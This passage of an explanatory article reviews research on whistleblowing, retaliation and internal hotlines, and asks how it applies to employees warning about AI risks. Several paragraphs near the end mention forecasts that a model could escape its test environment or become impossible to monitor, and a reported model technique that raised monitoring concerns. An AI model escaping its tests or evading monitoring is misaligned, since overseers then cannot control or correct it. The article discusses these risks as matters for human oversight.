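Later research tested whether the threat of whistleblowing deters fraud. In "Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?" (2022), Berger and Lee studied a 2010 law that lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. Some companies already faced a similar threat under state laws, so the new law changed less for them. Berger and Lee compared these companies with newly exposed ones and estimated that the law made the newly exposed companies 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. This is better evidence than comparing fraud before and after 2010, since anything that affected both groups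 equally would cancel out. But the researchers could not observe undetected fraud, so part of the estimated drop might reflect companies getting better at hiding it.

Reports may also change how the reported company behaves. "The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness" (Wilde, 2017) examined companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the US government. Compared with similar companies, they became less likely to misreport their finances and remained so for at least two years. Some of this improvement may have happened anyway, because employees tend to complain when a company is at its worst.

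### From a complaint to fewer injuries

Workplace safety resembles AI more closely than accounting does, because the harm is physical and the person complaining often fears an accident that hasn't happened yet. In "The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing", Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more complaints with the American workplace safety agency when states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Some people evidently see a danger and say nothing because they can't afford to be fired. Legal protection could have a similar effect if employees trust it.

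More complaints make workplaces safer only if somebody acts on them. The best evidence on whether inspections help comes from California, where the state's safety agency selected some workplaces for inspection at random. "Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

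Together, these two studies are reasonable evidence that protecting employees can reduce harm. But they are separate studies, and the Californian inspectors visited workplaces chosen by lottery rather than because of complaints. Complaints might send inspectors to more dangerous workplaces, where they could do more good, or to workplaces with more quarrels. The Californian inspectors also had detailed rules to enforce and could fine employers who broke them, whereas almost no inspectors have comparable rules and powers for AI models.

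### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the employees they could identify said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. These employees had publicly exposed large frauds. Somebody who tells a manager about a broken safety guard is probably less likely to face retaliation.

A 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of about 42,000 ordinary federal employees found a lower rate. About a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisals. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as a reprisal, so the figure may include some unrelated disappointments at work and miss retaliation they never noticed.

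Estimates of retaliation in private companies vary widely. A survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, found that 44% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2017 experienced retaliation. In its 2020 survey, the figure was 79%. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so part of the rise is probably due to differences in what people counted as retaliation or in who answered the survey.

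Retaliation appears common enough that a sensible employee would worry about it, but none of these numbers measures the risk for researchers at AI companies. They are in some ways better placed than most employees, because their skills are scarce and other developers may hire them. But developers care about secrecy, and a researcher with a reputation for sharing information with outsiders may struggle to get another job in the industry.

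### Why a busy hotline can be a good sign

A company may receive more internal reports than another because its employees trust the reporting system, even if it has fewer problems. Suppose that one company has 50 serious problems and its employees report 60% of them, while another has 100 and its employees report 10%. The first company receives 30 reports. The second receives only 10, and its managers are unaware of the other 90 problems.

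"Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done" (Edmondson, 1996), a study of drug errors in eight hospital units, found that units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to discuss mistakes, rather than more likely to make them. The sample is very small, but the finding shows why a count of reports can mislead.

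Stubben and Welch tested the idea on a much larger scale in "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" (2020). They obtained more than a million reports from over 900 American public companies through NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in them. In Harvard Business Review, they wrote that a company whose employees used the system considerably more than average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

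This does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because managers who encourage employees to speak up may also be less likely to break the law. Stubben and Welch adjusted for many differences between companies, but they could not measure everything about how each company treats its staff. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that settles complaints early may avoid court without fixing their cause.

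A large AI developer could run a better test by opening an independent reporting channel to its teams in random order over two years, and comparing how many serious faults reach released products from teams with and without the channel. Until then, a very low number of hotline reports would still be a useful warning sign. In 2023, NAVEX's median client received 1.57 reports for every 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would get about 80 a year, most of them probably about ordinary workplace matters. If it got only three, it would have good reason to ask whether its staff were afraid to report.

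### How much of this applies to AI?

Fraud is relatively easy to investigate because it breaks a known rule and usually leaves invoices, emails or bank records that an outsider can check. Some reports about AI are similar, such as a report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run or published a false result. The research on fraud should apply fairly well to these reports, and they may be the most valuable ones, because outsiders have no other way to learn about the deception.

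The Veterans Affairs case involved a slow computer tool, not fraud, but it was also easy to check because anyone with the claims data could repeat the analysis. Many faults in deployed AI systems can be measured the same way.

Forecasts are the hardest reports to assess. An employee may say that a model with a certain ability could escape its test environment, or that models will become impossible to monitor within two generations. Experts may disagree about the forecast even when they have seen the same evidence. Investigators can't settle the disagreement by finding a document, and a court can't easily decide whether managers who rejected the warning behaved badly or just judged the risk differently.

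Waiting to see what happens doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten employees each warn of a different disaster, and each disaster has an independent 10% chance of happening. All ten warnings are reasonable, but on average nine will look like false alarms. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 35% (0.9¹⁰), and managers who ignored every warning would then seem to have been right.

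Rewards would be especially hard to transfer to AI. The SEC pays tipsters out of penalties, but if a company builds a dangerous model without breaking the law, there is no penalty to share. A government could pay for any warning that a panel of experts found credible, but it would have to set the payment before anyone knew whether the warning was correct. A fund that covers whistleblowers' salaries and legal costs seems more practical, because it would reduce the financial risk of speaking up without encouraging dramatic predictions.

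Pay at AI companies may also discourage reporting. Many employees own shares in their employer, so a warning that delays a product can reduce their wealth. In a 2016 study of American companies, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those that gave more options were less likely to face whistleblower complaints. People at AI companies may therefore speak up less often than the research on fraud suggests.

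There are also only a handful of leading AI developers. An average across 900 companies is weak evidence of how one unusual company and its chief executive will respond to a warning.

### False alarms, leaks and mistrust

Managers who take every warning seriously will sometimes delay a good product unnecessarily, but many reports are well founded. In 2023, NAVEX's median client found enough evidence to confirm 45% of the reports it investigated. Forecasts about AI would probably be confirmed less often, but managers can take small precautions against dangers they consider unlikely. The two OpenAI employees, for example, were worried about monitoring during tests, and improving it would have been much less disruptive than cancelling the tests.

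Leaks can harm safety as well as profits. On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised concerns about monitoring. Korbak and colleagues say they did not leak the story and don't know who did. They add that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for models that can't be monitored. An employee who goes to the press with good intentions can therefore damage negotiations they know nothing about.

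This is a good argument for giving employees better ways to raise concerns inside the company, which most seem to want to do. The SEC has reported that roughly four in five of the employees who won its whistleblower rewards had first raised their concerns internally, even though the rewards could have tempted them to go straight to the government. Reward winners may not be typical of everyone who sends a tip, but the figure suggests that employers often get a chance to fix a problem before outsiders hear of it.

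The last worry is mistrust between managers and employees. Managers who expect leaks may tell fewer people about a model's problems, or stop writing them down, leaving fewer employees able to spot a danger. Employees who expect punishment may also say less. Korbak and colleagues write that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal left their former coworkers afraid to speak. They are not neutral, and no published survey of OpenAI's staff confirms their claim. But being unsure which conversations could get them fired is enough to make employees more cautious, whether or not they believe the three were innocent.

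OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without conceding anything about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules could cover what staff may share with an evaluator, which messaging apps they may use and who can approve an exception. They would also help the company, which could then cite the exact rule an employee had broken.
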